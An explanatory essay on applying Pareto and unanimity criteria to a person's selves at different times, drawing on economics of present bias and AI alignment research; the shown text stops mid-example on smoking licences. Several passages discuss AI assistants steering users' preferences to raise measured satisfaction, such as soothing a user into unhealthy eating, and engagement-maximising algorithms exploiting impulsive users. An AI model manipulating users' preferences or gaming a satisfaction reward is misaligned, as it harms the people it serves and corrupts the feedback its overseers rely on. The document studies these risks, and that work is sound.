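# Pareto and unanimity criteria across a person's temporal selves

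## Changing preferences and what it means for every self to agree

A person's preferences change over a lifetime, and sometimes within a week. Judging whether a decision was good for that person therefore requires choosing between the preferences they had before it, the ones they have afterwards, or some mixture. One approach is to apply Pareto and unanimity criteria, which economists normally use for groups of people, by treating the person at different times as members of a group and looking for changes that leave none of them worse off. Economists have applied these criteria to consumers who abandon their own plans, and AI researchers have more recently applied them to systems that can alter what their users want.

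*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the AI version of the problem with a short story. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

"Do what the user wants" has no single meaning here, because Alice made both requests and made the first one to defeat the second. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, as it usually would, Alice can never bind herself, which is what she asked it to help her do. If it follows the first, an adult cannot change her mind about lunch. Knowing more about Alice would not settle which request to follow. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the assistant's designers know every set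 of preferences a person could come to have, and how each arises, and they still find no clear answer.

Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. It soothes her, so she eats badly, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied. Alice endorses what happened at the end, though her earlier self might be horrified by it.

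The comparison with a quarrel between two people fails here because a mediator cannot create one of the neighbours, whereas an assistant can help shape the later Alice. A rule that lets the later Alice decide therefore rewards the assistant for making her easy to please. Letting the first Alice decide has the opposite defect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a user's past selves and none to the future ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built that way, whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if the user was bound to question them later. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more generally in *Constructive Alignment* that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, we cannot distinguish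 a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

The effects that researchers have measured in people who talk to real assistants are much milder than Alice's conversion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes of text chat. People rated the AI's support as better only if they had originally chosen AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it. In a separate 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language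 model shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, but the effect had weakened by the next task.

### Selves, policies and scores

A *temporal self* is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they have then. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), written after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. He might value staying child-free above being a parent before adopting, and the reverse afterwards. Pettigrew proposes treating the person as a collective of these selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of the rest. One can use this idea to keep a person's different preferences separate without believing that the person is literally several people.

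It is less obvious how much has to change before a new column is needed. Carroll and colleagues use θ (theta) for a person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want cannot separate them. They doubt that every fluctuation counts as a changed preference. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want breakfast, but it would be odd to call that a change of values. Some changes are just noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had more than 400 people decide, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. When the same pair came up again, people switched their answer around 6–20% of the time on average. Some participants seemed to have simplified the way they decided, while others seemed to vary at random, and the researchers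 argue that an AI system should not follow the random changes.

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the AI system does in each situation. "Refuse every fast-food order" is a policy, and so is "ask Alice to wait twenty minutes, then order it". The *reward function* of a self, written $R_\theta$, is the set of numbers by which that self scores what happens. To score a policy, a self adds up its numbers over every step of the period in question. Since the same policy can turn out differently by luck, it takes the average over the possible courses of events, weighted by their probability. The result is the *expected total reward* of policy π for self θ:

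$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \pi)\,\big[R_\theta(c_1) + R_\theta(c_2) + \dots + R_\theta(c_H)\big]$$

Here $c$ is one possible course of events, $P(c \mid \pi)$ is its probability under the policy $\pi$, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each $c_k$ consists of the situation at step $k$, what the system does in it, and the situation that follows.

Because θ stays the same throughout the sum, each self scores the whole course of events, including the parts that the person will live through with other preferences. Suppose a policy leads to ten fast-food lunches in June. January Alice might score each lunch at −5, although she will not be the one eating them, for a total of −50. June Alice might score each at +3, for a total of +30. If the lunches have only an even chance of happening, the expected totals are −25 and +15.

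### Improvement, efficiency and unanimity

Given scores of this kind, the criteria are simple. The table gives invented scores for three policies that Alice's assistant might follow. Earlier Alice scores them out of 10 and later Alice out of 100, for a reason explained below.

| Policy | Earlier Alice (out of 10) | Later Alice (out of 100) | Pareto efficient? | Passes the unanimity test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
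| Stay out of food orders (baseline) | 3 | 40 | No | Yes |
| Refuse all fast food | 9 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Suggest a healthier version of each order | 5 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that is worse for no self and better for at least one. Moving from the first row to the third is a Pareto improvement because both scores rise, but moving from the first to the second is not, because later Alice's score drops from 40 to 10. An option is *Pareto efficient* if no available option is a Pareto improvement on it. Staying out of food orders is not efficient, because both selves score higher in the third row. Refusing all fast food is efficient, because every other option gives earlier Alice a lower score.

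The *unanimity test* instead accepts a policy only if no counted self ranks it below the *baseline*, the course of events used for comparison. Refusal fails because of later Alice's 10. The baseline always passes, since no self ranks it below itself. "Agreement" here is weak because a self that is indifferent between a policy and the baseline counts as agreeing.

So efficiency compares an option with every other available option, while the unanimity test compares it only with the baseline. An option's result on one test can therefore change while its result on the other stays the same. If we add a fourth policy that scores 6 and 70, suggesting healthier versions is no longer efficient, though it still passes the unanimity test. Suppose instead that we keep the three policies and make refusal the baseline, on the ground that Alice's first instruction is already in force. The efficiency column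 doesn't change, but only refusal now passes the unanimity test, because earlier Alice would be worse off under either alternative.

Neither condition is very useful alone. Any option that one self likes strictly best is efficient, however badly the other self does under it, so efficiency does not prevent sacrificing one Alice to the other. The unanimity test protects both, but an assistant that never does anything passes it. Carroll and colleagues therefore require both conditions in their proposed formal test for AI policies.

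### Why unanimity attracts

The first attraction of Pareto efficiency is that the scores of different selves do not have to be on the same scale, as the odd scales in the table show. Suppose someone adds the two columns of scores and takes the policy with the highest sum. Suggesting healthier versions wins with 65, against 43 for staying out and 19 for refusal. If later Alice instead marks out of 5, with her opinions unchanged, her scores become 2, 0.5 and 3, the sums become 5, 9.5 and 8, and refusal wins. The last two columns of the table are the same under either scheme because they depend only on comparisons within a column. Carroll and colleagues name this as the main advantage of settling for Pareto efficiency over a finer rule for dividing the gains.

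Carroll and colleagues doubt that even a careful designer could find the right common scale, partly because of what they call strategic voting between selves. If earlier Alice knows that somebody will add up the scores, she has reason to give fast food a much lower score so that the sum goes her way. Later Alice then has reason to exaggerate even more in the other direction, and the two could continue indefinitely. Under a unanimity test, multiplying all of one's scores by a hundred achieves nothing, though a self could still lie about which of two policies it prefers. Pettigrew's collective needs weights as well as a scale. He holds that the present self owes something to future selves, and to past selves that made sacrifices for it, but he grants that this doesn't settle how large each weight should be.

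The second attraction of unanimity is that nobody has to decide which self is the real one. Economists face that question when they study people with present bias, who give extra weight to the present over all later times. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, report that behavioural economists typically judge by the preferences of the first self, who makes the plan, and that critics call this unfair to later selves. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, treat the question of which self has normative authority as unresolved. A unanimity test doesn't require an answer, because an option that every self accepts is acceptable whichever self has authority.

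Carroll and colleagues doubt that AI designers can avoid the question by finding a person's "true" reward function beneath their changing preferences. They doubt that such a function exists, and argue that designers couldn't find it if it did. Designers would have to infer it from inconsistent and biased feedback, which is impossible in general without assumptions about the biases, or put the person into a state of mind so calm and well informed that their feedback needed no correction, and nobody is ever in that state.

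### Endorsing an outcome, endorsing the influence, and feeling good

The question "Would every self endorse it?" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over these criteria comes from that ambiguity. The scores in the table record whether a self endorses an *outcome*, that is, whether that self ranks everything that happens under the policy above or below the baseline.

A self can endorse an outcome and still object to how it came about. Later Alice may be glad to be free of her worries about food, yet resent the assistant's attempt to talk her out of them when she learns of it. Her approval may also be a product of the influence. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a version of this problem for governments that "nudge" citizens towards certain choices. By a well-known test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged are better off as judged by themselves. But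 if the nudge leads to an experience that changes their values, they may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. A unanimity test removes part of this worry by including the earlier self's judgment, but both selves are still judging the outcome rather than the influence that led to it.

The formula above shows why. $R_\theta$ scores situations and the system's actions, so earlier Alice can give a low score to the act of soothing her, but it can't score the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in their framework a self can approve of being influenced only implicitly, when a policy that happens to influence it also scores best. Kanwal and Tran assess the course of events separately from the influence. One of their conditions limits how dissatisfied a person may be with the course of events, judged by their final preferences. Other conditions limit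 the influence itself, including how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

Feeling good under a policy is different from wanting it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internals to make it seek a personal relationship with the user more or less strongly. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People also grew sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. They wanted the conversations more while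 enjoying them less, and the researchers found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

A unanimity test requires comparing the month as a whole with a month without the AI, and neither the enjoyment nor the wanting is a judgement that the month with the AI went better. A designer who filled in the table with ratings collected at the end of each chat would record how each session felt to the self who had just had it. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the sort developers typically use to train AI models systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

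## Planners, doers, and people who do or do not foresee their own choices

Economists began to treat one person as several selves to explain why people commonly abandon their plans even when nothing unexpected happens. These selves are easier to handle than the two Alices because they usually like the same things and disagree only about when to have them. One can therefore calculate what each self would accept, and see how a unanimity test treats two people who differ only in how well they predict their own behaviour.

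### Why people drop their own plans

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined someone who picks the plan that looks best today for spending a fixed stock of savings over a set period. He ruled out risk and surprises, then asked whether this person would stick to the plan if free to reconsider it later.

That depends on how the person *discounts* the future, meaning how much less weight they give to something because it is further off. Strotz separates this from caring about a particular date. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. But if they give the champagne less weight in March merely because September is far away, the weight will grow as September approaches. Seen from the present date τ, the value of a plan is

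$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u\big(C(t),t\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption at date $t$, $u$ measures the pleasure it gives at that date, and λ is the weight on a pleasure at distance $t-\tau$ from the present date, τ. As time passes, τ moves forward and λ shifts with it, while the rest of the formula stays the same.

The best plan spreads the savings so that a little extra consumption, once weighted, would be worth the same at every date. The plan therefore depends on the ratios between the weights of different dates. Under *exponential discounting*, each extra year of distance shrinks the weight by the same proportion, so the weight of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, and the person has no reason to revise the plan. Strotz proves that exponential discounting is the only pattern of this kind that guarantees this.

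Suppose instead that someone has £120 to spend over three dates and gives the present a weight of 1 and every later date a weight of ½. If pleasure grows with the logarithm of spending, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. The first self therefore spends £60 and plans £30 for each of the other dates. When the second date arrives, it has a weight of 1 and the third still has ½, so the second self spends £40 of the remaining £60 and leaves £20. The second self changes the plan even though it has learned nothing new and enjoys the same things as the first.

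### Binding oneself, or planning around oneself

Strotz describes two remedies for people who foresee this. One is *precommitment*, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took an academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier money. Laibson, an economist who later worked on the same problem, gives the example of signing up to give a seminar to make oneself write the paper. Alice's first request to her assistant is also a precommitment. Strotz thought people would bind themselves much more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

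The other remedy is *consistent planning*, in which the person rejects any plan they would not carry out and chooses the best of the rest. To find that plan, Strotz proposed that at each moment the person replace their real discount function with an exponential one that falls equally steeply at the present moment, and consume accordingly.

The recipe was wrong, as Robert Pollak showed in 1968. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, explains the counterexample, which uses logarithmic pleasure and so fits the £120 case. A first self with foresight knows that the second will spend two-thirds of whatever remains. If the first self spends $c$, the value of the outcome is

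$$\ln c + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big[\tfrac23(120-c)\big] + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big[\tfrac13(120-c)\big]$$

The fractions ⅔ and ⅓ only add a constant, so the first self maximises $\ln c + \ln(120-c)$ by spending £60. This is exactly what someone without foresight would spend, even though the first self wishes the second self would spend less. Under Strotz's recipe, the first self spends about £69. Translated loosely from his continuous time, the recipe continues the drop from 1 to ½ between the first two dates, giving weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and ignores the third date's actual weight of ½. A consistent planner has to consider the whole future, not just the steepness of discounting at the present moment. The exact match between people with and without foresight occurs only with logarithmic utility. Shefrin notes that under other utility functions foresight can make the first self spend either more or less.

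Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits Pollak with the terms *naive*, for planners who do not foresee that their later selves will want to revise the plan, and *sophisticated*, for those who do. Pollak's correction also led economists to analyse the sophisticated person as a series of players in a game, each choosing with the next one's response in mind. Such a person will follow the plan they settle on, but it can be worse for every self than some plan they cannot keep. This possibility matters in the Pareto analysis of saving.

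### A planner in charge of doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1981), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, instead divided the person into a far-sighted *planner*, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of *doers*, one for each period. Each doer cares only about its own period and, left alone, would spend everything within reach. The planner cannot spend or save directly, so it has to influence the doers.

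The planner can do that in two ways. One is to impose a rule that rules out some options, such as a ban on borrowing or an automatic payment into a pension. The other is to leave the choice to the doer but make indulgence less enjoyable, through guilt or willpower. This second method takes effort, which is itself unpleasant. A strict rule takes less effort but cannot adapt to circumstances. In an earlier version of the paper, Thaler and Shefrin (1977) described this as adding the means of control that Strotz's model lacked. They borrowed from the economic theory of agency, which studies how an owner gets employees with other interests to do what the owner wants. When Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) wrote that lack of self-control can stop people from carrying out the best plan even when they can work it out.

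Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain how people could keep rules that nothing outside them enforces. People do not remember their past motives well, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A single lapse then becomes a precedent that weakens later restraint, and the fear of setting one gives them a reason to keep the rule today.

Planners and doers are hard to fit into a unanimity test. Mitrouchev and Buonomo observe that the two can exist at the same moment, as when the doer urges a person to eat a cake and the planner holds them back. The planner and doer are then parts of one temporal self. If we still gave each doer a vote, the doers would block almost any saving, because moving £10 from January to June is a loss to January's doer, who doesn't care about June. If only the planner voted, one self would again be deciding for the others.

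Shefrin argues that the evidence since 1981 fits the planner-doer model better than it fits a game among calculating selves. He helped invent the planner-doer model, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument is a good reason for caution about the calculations below. They assume that each self reasons perfectly from its own preferences, which few people do in everyday choices such as going to the cinema.

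### Four films and one coupon

Most later work represents present bias with a simpler form of discounting that Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968. The self living at time $t$ values what happens as

$$U_t = u(t) + \beta\big[\delta u(t+1) + \delta^2 u(t+2) + \dots\big]$$

Here $u(t)$ is the pleasure or displeasure felt at time $t$, and δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. The parameter β, which lies between 0 and 1, represents present bias and reduces the weight of everything that is not happening now. If β equals 1, there is no bias.

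In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. Suppose β = ½, δ = 1, and each hour of work has a disutility of 1. In February both options lie in the future, so they count as 3.5 and 4, and the person prefers the seven hours. On 1 April the seven hours count as 7 while the eight still count as 4, so the person puts the work off.

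Their cinema example has the same β and δ. Someone has a coupon for one film and can't afford to pay for another. Over the next four Saturdays the cinema will show a mediocre film worth 3, a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and a Johnny Depp film worth 13. Each Saturday the person either uses the coupon or waits, and can't commit to a later week. The table gives the value each week's self places on that week's film and the later ones. A film counts in full in its own week and at half in earlier weeks.

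| | Film in week 1 | Film in week 2 | Film in week 3 | Film in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self in week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Self in week 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

A person without present bias would simply compare 3, 5, 8 and 13, and wait for week 4.

A naive person expects to behave that way from next week on. In week 1 they compare 3 now with 6.5 for the Depp film, and wait. In week 2 they compare 5 with 6.5, and wait again. In week 3 the great film is worth 8 and the Depp film is still worth 6.5, so they use the coupon on the great film. They miss the Depp film, the best one, even though they had intended until that Saturday to see it.

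The sophisticated person reasons backwards. In week 3 they would give in and see that week's film, because it is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5. So in week 2, waiting means seeing the week-3 film, which is worth 4 to them at that point, and they would choose the good film, worth 5. In week 1, waiting therefore means seeing the week-2 film, which is worth 2.5 at that point, so they see the mediocre film, worth 3, immediately.

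Sophisticated people end up with the worst film on the list because they foresee their own weakness. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when pleasures are immediate, even a slight present bias can leave such people much worse off if their plans can unravel over enough steps. Naive people avoid this because they keep believing that waiting will be worthwhile.

When the unpleasant part comes first, foresight helps. In a companion example, the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. Someone without present bias writes it in week 1 and misses only the mediocre film. The naive person puts it off every week and misses the Johnny Depp film. In week 1, for instance, giving up 3 now seems worse to them than giving up 5 next week at half weight. The sophisticated person knows that in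 week 3 they would put it off until week 4, so they write it in week 2. They still put it off in week 1, because they know the delay will last only a week.

### Would every self accept the booking?

Suppose an AI assistant uses the coupon to book the week-4 film on the first day, and the user cannot cancel. The baseline is what the user would have done without the assistant.

For the sophisticated user, the baseline is the mediocre film in week 1. The first self values the booking at 6.5 and the baseline at 3. The formula puts no weight on past pleasures, so from week 2 onwards the later selves value the baseline at 0 and the booking at 6.5, 6.5 and 13. They would still prefer the booking even if they counted the past film at its full value of 3. Every self gains, so the booking passes the unanimity test.

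For the naive user, the baseline is the great film in week 3. The first and second selves gain from the booking, which they value at 6.5, compared with 4 for the great film. The fourth self also gains, since the Depp film is worth 13 and a film seen last week is worth at most 8. But the third self values the booking at 6.5 and the great film at 8, so it objects and the booking fails.

These two users have the same present bias and the same opinion of every film, and the assistant does the same thing for both. The verdicts differ because the users would have gone to the cinema in different weeks if left alone, which is an instance of a wider difficulty in choosing a baseline. Oddly, under this test, the assistant may help only the user who understands the problem. No other booking would pass for the naive user, because the first self would object to either of the earlier films. For the sophisticated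 user, week 3 would also pass, but neither week 3 nor week 4 is a Pareto improvement on the other, because the third self prefers week 3 and the first prefers week 4.

The verdicts reverse when the task is writing the report. Suppose the assistant insists on week 1, as a person without present bias would choose. The naive user would otherwise miss the Depp film, and the first self prefers giving up 3 now to giving up 13 later, which counts as 6.5. The later selves would also rather have the report behind them, so the policy passes. The sophisticated user would otherwise write the report in week 2. The first self would rather give up 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, than 3 today, so it objects. This fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's general result for such one-off activities. When rewards are immediate, naive people always choose a Pareto-efficient course but sophisticated people may not. When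 costs are immediate, the reverse is true.

If an assistant asked permission in week 1 to make the booking, the sophisticated user would be glad of it, but the naive user would see no need for it, because they expect to wait for the Depp film anyway. The naive user believes the booking and the baseline are both worth 6.5, so even a small fee would put them off. Their first self is in fact better off with the booking, by 6.5 to 4, but the assistant can learn this only by predicting the user's behaviour better than the user does. A unanimity test based on what users say they would accept can therefore give a different result from one based on their preferences and an accurate forecast of their behaviour.

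A designer also cannot assume that most users are of one kind. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. They join savings clubs and book themselves into alcohol clinics, which only makes sense if they distrust their later selves, yet they still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lack today. Laibson has read large holdings in pensions and houses as evidence of sophistication, but Tyson thinks that retirement plans may be better explained as schemes by which employers and governments steer people who never asked for restraint.

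O'Donoghue and Rabin themselves find the Pareto criterion too strict, because it cannot rank two courses when nearly every self prefers one and a single self prefers the other, as with the naive user's booking. They judge from a *long-run perspective* instead. They imagine a self in week 0, with no decision to make and no film showing, who weighs all four weeks equally and so prefers 13 to 8. Strotz had similarly suggested letting people bind themselves as long as the binding began a couple of years later, because today's Mr Smith can judge between the Mr Smiths of 1960 and 1970 as well as anybody.

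It is sensible to choose a film from the standpoint of week 0, but doing so overrules the third self, and this needs justification. Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote Cass Sunstein's remark that what doers do may be among the best experiences of their lives, even if they would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regret it later. Strotz gave practical advice but thought the ethical question might have no answer. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, and comparing their gains is as hard as comparing those of different people.

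### Impatience and changed values

The four selves at the cinema all think the Depp film is the best, and they would agree about any choice between weeks still ahead of all of them. The framework of Carroll and colleagues can represent these selves if θ is the week in which a self lives and each situation includes the week. $R_\theta$ then counts a film at full value if it falls in week θ and at half value if it comes later.

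Selves with different values don't have this common ground. Suppose the user has stopped liking Johnny Depp by week 4 and scores the film at 2. No adjustment for impatience would make that self agree with the first one. The long-run perspective doesn't help either, because a self in week 0 would still need an opinion of Johnny Depp.

The assistant's powers differ too. The impatient third self will turn up on the third Saturday whatever the assistant does, and a booking changes only that self's options. But an assistant that can shape preferences, as Alice's could, might advertise the Depp film until the third self valued it at 17. A week before the film, that self would count it as 8.5, more than 8, so the objection to the booking would disappear if the test counted only the preferences of the third self who actually turned up.

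Impatience can be influenced. Strotz supposed that most of us are born discounting the near future steeply and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan consistently. In some people the training changes only their behaviour, and they still lapse into binges and splurges. In others it changes their tastes, so that they no longer feel tempted. An assistant that gave users reminders and deadlines would change only their behaviour. One that raised a user's β from ½ to 1 would change the user's tastes. It would also remove the third self's objection, since that self would now prefer 13 to 8, but this would be preference steering even if most people would call it an improvement.

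### An impulsive user and an algorithm that counts minutes

The assistant in the cinema example tries to help, whereas *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who face an algorithm designed to keep them as long as possible. Much like the planner and the doer, each user has a rational side that decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers and an impulsive side that decides how long to stay. The algorithm observes what the user does and updates its estimate of what kind of user it has.

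Shirali gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. When the algorithm plays the singer, the person listens for a long time, and the algorithm is rewarded for that. Other users do want the singer, so this person is harder to distinguish from them. The person's rational side can refuse to listen. Refusing gives the algorithm information about the person and reduces its reward for recommending the singer, but the person also loses whatever value they would have gotten from listening.

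Refusal pays only for users who look far enough ahead. Let the singer be worth $r_a$ to the user each time and the calm music $r_b$, which is larger, and let the user multiply rewards by γ for each step of delay. Where the other users have made the singer the algorithm's default, a user who always accepts gets $r_a$ at every step, for a total of $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. One who refuses gets nothing at the first step and $r_b$ from then on, for a total of $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better if γ exceeds $r_a/r_b$. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that the user takes into account:

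$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

If the singer is worth 8 and the calm music 10, the user must look more than five steps ahead to get rid of the singer. If the singer is worth 9, the user must look more than ten steps ahead. The closer the tempting item's value is to that of the better one, the further ahead the user must look. Users who don't look far enough ahead go along with the algorithm completely, and Shirali describes them as having been aligned to its objective.

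The platform can help with a small design change, such as adding a button that only signals disinterest and takes a little effort to press. The user can then send the signal without refusing every time. Suppose the effort counts as a loss of 1, and the singer keeps the user listening twice as long as the calm music does. With rewards of 8 and 10, Shirali's formula then gives a critical horizon of 3.5 steps instead of five.

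These figures depend on strong assumptions. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, which naive users would find difficult, and that the algorithm has information on how each kind of user behaves. Shirali also leaves out content creators, who might respond by producing more tempting content. A user's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so the algorithm can learn about the user and exploit the impulsive side but cannot change what the user wants. Success means getting the algorithm to serve the rational side, and the impulsive side's preferences count only as an obstacle.

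## Pareto comparisons among the selves of one consumer

In the cinema example, the booking harmed the third self and gave it little in return. But many choices that trouble people with present bias, such as saving, exercising and smoking, recur. If a rule restrains every self, each loses from its own restraint but gains from the restraint of the others, so all of them may accept the rule even though none would follow it alone.

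### A sacrifice that every self refuses

Suppose that in each of T periods a person can give up 1, in money or effort, to gain 1.5 in the next period. The person has present bias with β = ½ and no other discounting. Each self would lose 1 now and value the later gain at only 0.75, leaving it 0.25 worse off, so every self refuses and none gains anything.

Now suppose that some arrangement binds all T selves to pay. The first self still loses 0.25 on its own payment. But it gains 0.25 on every later one, because the cost and the benefit then both lie in the future and count as 0.5 and 0.75. There are T − 1 later payments, so the first self's net gain is

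$$0.25(T-1) - 0.25 = 0.25(T-2)$$

With one payer, the first self loses and vetoes the arrangement. With two, it breaks even, which passes the unanimity test but is not a strict gain. With three or more, it gains.

The later selves are easier to satisfy because each receives what the previous self gives up, as well as making its own sacrifice. In the table, the first three selves make sacrifices and the fourth only receives.

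| Self | Change in its own period | Value of the arrangement, ignoring the past | Value, counting the past in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All four selves agree only about the arrangement as a whole. Self 3 would rather keep the 1.5 it has just received and pay nothing, so it would stop the arrangement at its turn if it could. A naive first self would object to an arrangement of any length, because it expects later selves to pay without being forced.

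### How many selves it takes

The sacrifice is a special case of a model by Caliendo and Findley, in which a tree bears one fruit per period. The person can eat the fruit at once for a pleasure of $c^-$ or let it ripen for one period and eat it for a larger pleasure of $c^+$. After that it rots. A self at time zero, before the first fruit appears, wants every fruit to ripen. The selves who face the fruit eat it unripe if β is less than $c^-/c^+$, and they foresee that their successors will too.

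Let N be the number of selves after time zero, including the last one, who has only a ripe fruit to eat. The time-zero plan then makes every self strictly better off exactly when

$$N > 2 + \frac{c^- - \beta c^+}{\beta\,(c^+ - c^-)}$$

With the numbers used above, the plan benefits every self only if N is more than three, so it needs at least three selves who give up fruit and one who only receives it. If ripe fruit tastes twice as good as unripe fruit, three selves are enough when β is 0.4, and 11 are needed when β is 0.1. If ripe fruit is only a third better, it takes 6 selves when β is 0.4 and 29 when β is 0.1. Two selves are never enough, because there is then only one fruit and the first self prefers to eat it. If the tree lives forever, the plan benefits every self at any level of present bias.

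Surprisingly, agreement becomes easier as the number of selves grows. Caliendo and Findley explain that a self with few successors largely controls what happens, so the outcome is close to what it wants. With more selves, the first self still gives up only one unripe fruit under the plan, but without the plan more of its successors act against its wishes.

Their other example is a cake of fixed size, where each extra mouthful on the same day gives less pleasure than the last. If the cake must last a week and the person has β = ½, their formulas imply that the person, left alone, will eat 25% on the first day, then 21%, 18%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 4%. The time-zero plan is to eat a seventh each day. If past cake counts for nothing, all seven selves prefer the plan. If it counts in full, the selves on the third and fourth days narrowly prefer the uneven slices, because the big ones are mostly in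 the past and count in full, while the small ones are in the future and count half. If the cake must last eight days, those selves no longer object to the plan.

The weight people give to past pleasures therefore matters, but nobody knows what it is. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had complained that Pareto comparisons among selves usually assume this weight is zero, with no evidence for that or any other figure. Caliendo and Findley respond by trying a range of weights. For values of β from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold in the cake example is four to six selves if the past counts for nothing and eight or nine if it counts in full. In the fruit example, the threshold is the same whatever the weight.

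Every self can gain from a plan, but by very different amounts. With a milder bias (β = 0.8, δ = 0.95) and no weight on the past, the first day's self would give up 0.85% of the cake to have the plan, while the last day's self would give up about a third.

The result also depends on each self caring about the others. If each cared only about its own period, like the doers in Thaler and Shefrin's model, the first self would see its payment as a pure loss. Caliendo and Findley acknowledge that the threshold then disappears and that any departure from what the selves would do on their own hurts at least one of them.

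### From generations to selves

This use of the Pareto criterion began with families. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied generations that each care about their descendants, but less than they care about themselves. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, believe this was the first Pareto analysis of the problem. They credit Goldman (1979), in *Intertemporally Inconsistent Preferences and the Rate of Consumption*, with implicitly applying the same standard to the selves of one person.

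Goldman also saw that if we identify a self by its history as well as by the date, different histories produce different selves, and no self exists in both to compare them. The usual way to avoid this problem is to identify selves by date alone, so that Tuesday's self is the same self whether or not Monday's self saved. This is reasonable when Monday's self changes only the bank balance.

David Laibson then applied the formula for generations to individual saving. According to Caliendo and Findley, he showed in 1996 that if a person lives forever, every self is better off under the saving rate the person would commit to at time zero than under the rate they actually choose. People can rarely commit so fully. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* analyses a weaker device, an asset whose owner must start the sale one period before receiving the money. Today's self cannot spend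 the asset on impulse but can still arrange for tomorrow's self to spend it.

### Smoking and compensation

Cigarette taxes are a popular remedy for present bias, and economists have defended them by arguing that they help smokers follow their own plans. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla point out that taxes alone fail the Pareto test. A young smoker may welcome a tax that will restrain her for forty years, but an old smoker pays the same tax with few later selves left to protect. The old smoker is like the last self to sacrifice in the sacrifice example, if the arrangement had started only at that self's turn.

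Their alternative is a smoking licence, which they work out for a life of three periods. The smoker buys the licence in the first period. In the second, she pays a tax on her cigarettes but receives a lump sum equal to the tax the government expects to collect from her. If the tax is £2 a packet and the government expects her to buy 100 packets, it gives her £200 whether she buys 100 or none. Each packet she skips still saves her £2 in tax, so she smokes less. In the third period she receives a small bonus.

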